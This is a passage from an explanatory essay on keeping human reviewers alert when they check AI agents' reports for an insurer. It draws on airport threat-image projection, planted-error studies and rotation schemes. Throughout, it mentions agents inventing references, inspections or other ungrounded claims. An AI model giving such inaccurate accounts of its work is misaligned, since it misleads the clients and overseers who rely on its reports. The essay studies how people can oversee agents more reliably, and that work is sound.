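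Planted targets led to more hits than double reading but also more false alarms, and did not convincingly improve sensitivity. In the letter task, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe had intended to follow the experiments with a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

### Planting ungrounded claims

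Researchers have planted errors in AI work to measure how many people catch, as in the study of doctors and AI-drafted replies. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing this routinely with agents' work, and giving a reviewer who misses a planted error a break, a different task or more training. They do not test the proposal. An insurer could adapt the airport method like this:

1. Take a past report whose log shows that every claim is grounded.
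2. Replace one claim with an ungrounded one, preferably copied from a recent agent's report.
3. Put the report in the reviewer's queue at an unpredictable time, and make sure it can't reach a client.
4. Ask her which claims she doubts and what evidence she would request.
5. Show her the log as soon as she answers.

The queue should also include past reports that are brief or untidy but fully grounded, so that the insurer can tell whether reviewers are recognizing ungrounded reports or just flagging more reports overall. Buser and colleagues could not make this distinction because the airport's system did not record false alarms on ordinary bags in a usable form.

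Greater suspicion can cost more than it saves. The reviewer in the earlier example flags 60% of ungrounded reports and 15% of grounded ones. If planted errors made her as suspicious as her colleague, who flags 85% and 40%, she would flag 250 more reports in every 1,000. Checking them at £20 a call would cost £5,000. Each ungrounded report she catches saves £400, so if 20% of reports were ungrounded, she would catch 50 more and save £20,000. If only 2% were ungrounded, she would catch five more and save £2,000, which is less than the checks would cost.

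Feedback should therefore cover false alarms as well as misses. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reading mammograms became too ready to report cancer because summaries exaggerated how many cancers they had missed.

Planted errors can also train people to catch the wrong thing. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, frequently showing people tools helped them find a rare tool, but frequently showing them water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. A reviewer who sees many planted fake references may likewise get no better at spotting an inspection that never happened. If new agents rarely invent references, she will be practising on an error that has mostly disappeared. The insurer should keep replacing the planted claims with ones from current agents' reports, and drop those that almost everyone catches.

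The planted claims also have to look natural. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. Poorly aligned items were easier to detect, but the effect was small. Without them, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. An insurer's staff might write planted claims in a recognisable style, and reviewers could learn to spot the style instead of the missing support.

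A more serious danger is that people will assume anything that wasn't planted is safe. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may make this mistake about a bag once the system shows that it contains no planted item. A reviewer who doubts a claim and learns that nobody planted it has to keep investigating, because an agent could have invented it.

Managers may also want to use the scores to judge staff. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold. But Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted items per person to rank screeners even moderately reliably, and more when most screeners did well. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted claims might have a true detection rate between 58% and 92%. Mitchell and colleagues caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance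 and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing agents any better.

### Rotation and limits on review load

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents take compulsory breaks, share long or high-stakes tasks in shifts, and rotate between tasks or between working with and without AI. They also want employers to stop rewarding people for the number of approvals. Breaks and shifts are meant to keep reviewers alert, while periods without AI also give them practice. Mitchell and colleagues borrow these ideas from other fields and do not test them on people who review agents' work.

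At the European airport, screeners usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes. Since all of them rotated, the study cannot show whether rotation helped. Screeners have to keep up with arriving passengers, but a finished report can wait, so breaks between reports should be easy to arrange. Handing over a half-finished review is harder, because the second reviewer has to learn what the first already knew about the building and may assume that the first checked the survey.

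A limit on the number of reports may matter more than the timing of breaks. In Lijo's example, the best checking time was 12.3 minutes per draft when 10% of drafts contained an error. An underwriter with 40 such reports would need more than eight hours just to check them, and regular breaks would not reduce that time.

One oncologist in the cancer study had a rule based on behaviour instead of time. After approving three of the AI's plans in a row without real scrutiny, the oncologist would review a case without the AI. Such a rule adds almost no work when it isn't needed, but it relies on people noticing their own inattention. A program could count very quick approvals for them, though some reports can properly be approved quickly.

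### The case for letting some skills go

All these remedies take time from other work to preserve a skill that people may not need. Few accountants practise long division, and students who use calculators have become better at solving problems. Human reviewers also set a low standard, since the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies missed most of the errors. If a machine can do better, spending money on the machine instead of on keeping people in practice might save more clients or patients.

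Mitchell and colleagues consider a related argument, that people will need to oversee AI less as it aligns better with what they want. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations require human oversight now. An organisation that let the skill decline might still have to employ an overseer, who could not do the job.

For the case to hold, the machine would have to catch more ungrounded claims than people who have stayed in practice, without raising too many false alarms. Comparing it only with people who have lost the skill would make it look better than it is. Its mistakes would also have to differ from the agent's, or it would fail to flag the agent's guesses.

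The organisation would need a way to cope when the AI is unavailable. One dosimetrist in the cancer study said she would struggle to keep up with her cases if the hospital took the AI away. Some patients cannot wait a week, although a flood report perhaps can.

Finally, people must not need the skill for anything else, such as judging a machine's work. Checking that a reference exists nearly meets all these conditions, because a program does it well and people learn little from doing it by hand. Judging whether a drainage study supports a conclusion meets them less well, because it draws on the same knowledge that helps an engineer notice what the study left out.

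Even if the conditions hold today, a new agent may make errors that the machine misses. The insurer would have to keep testing the machine on recent reports, which would require somebody to work out which claims in them were grounded. A few people would therefore need to stay in practice even if most reviewers did not.
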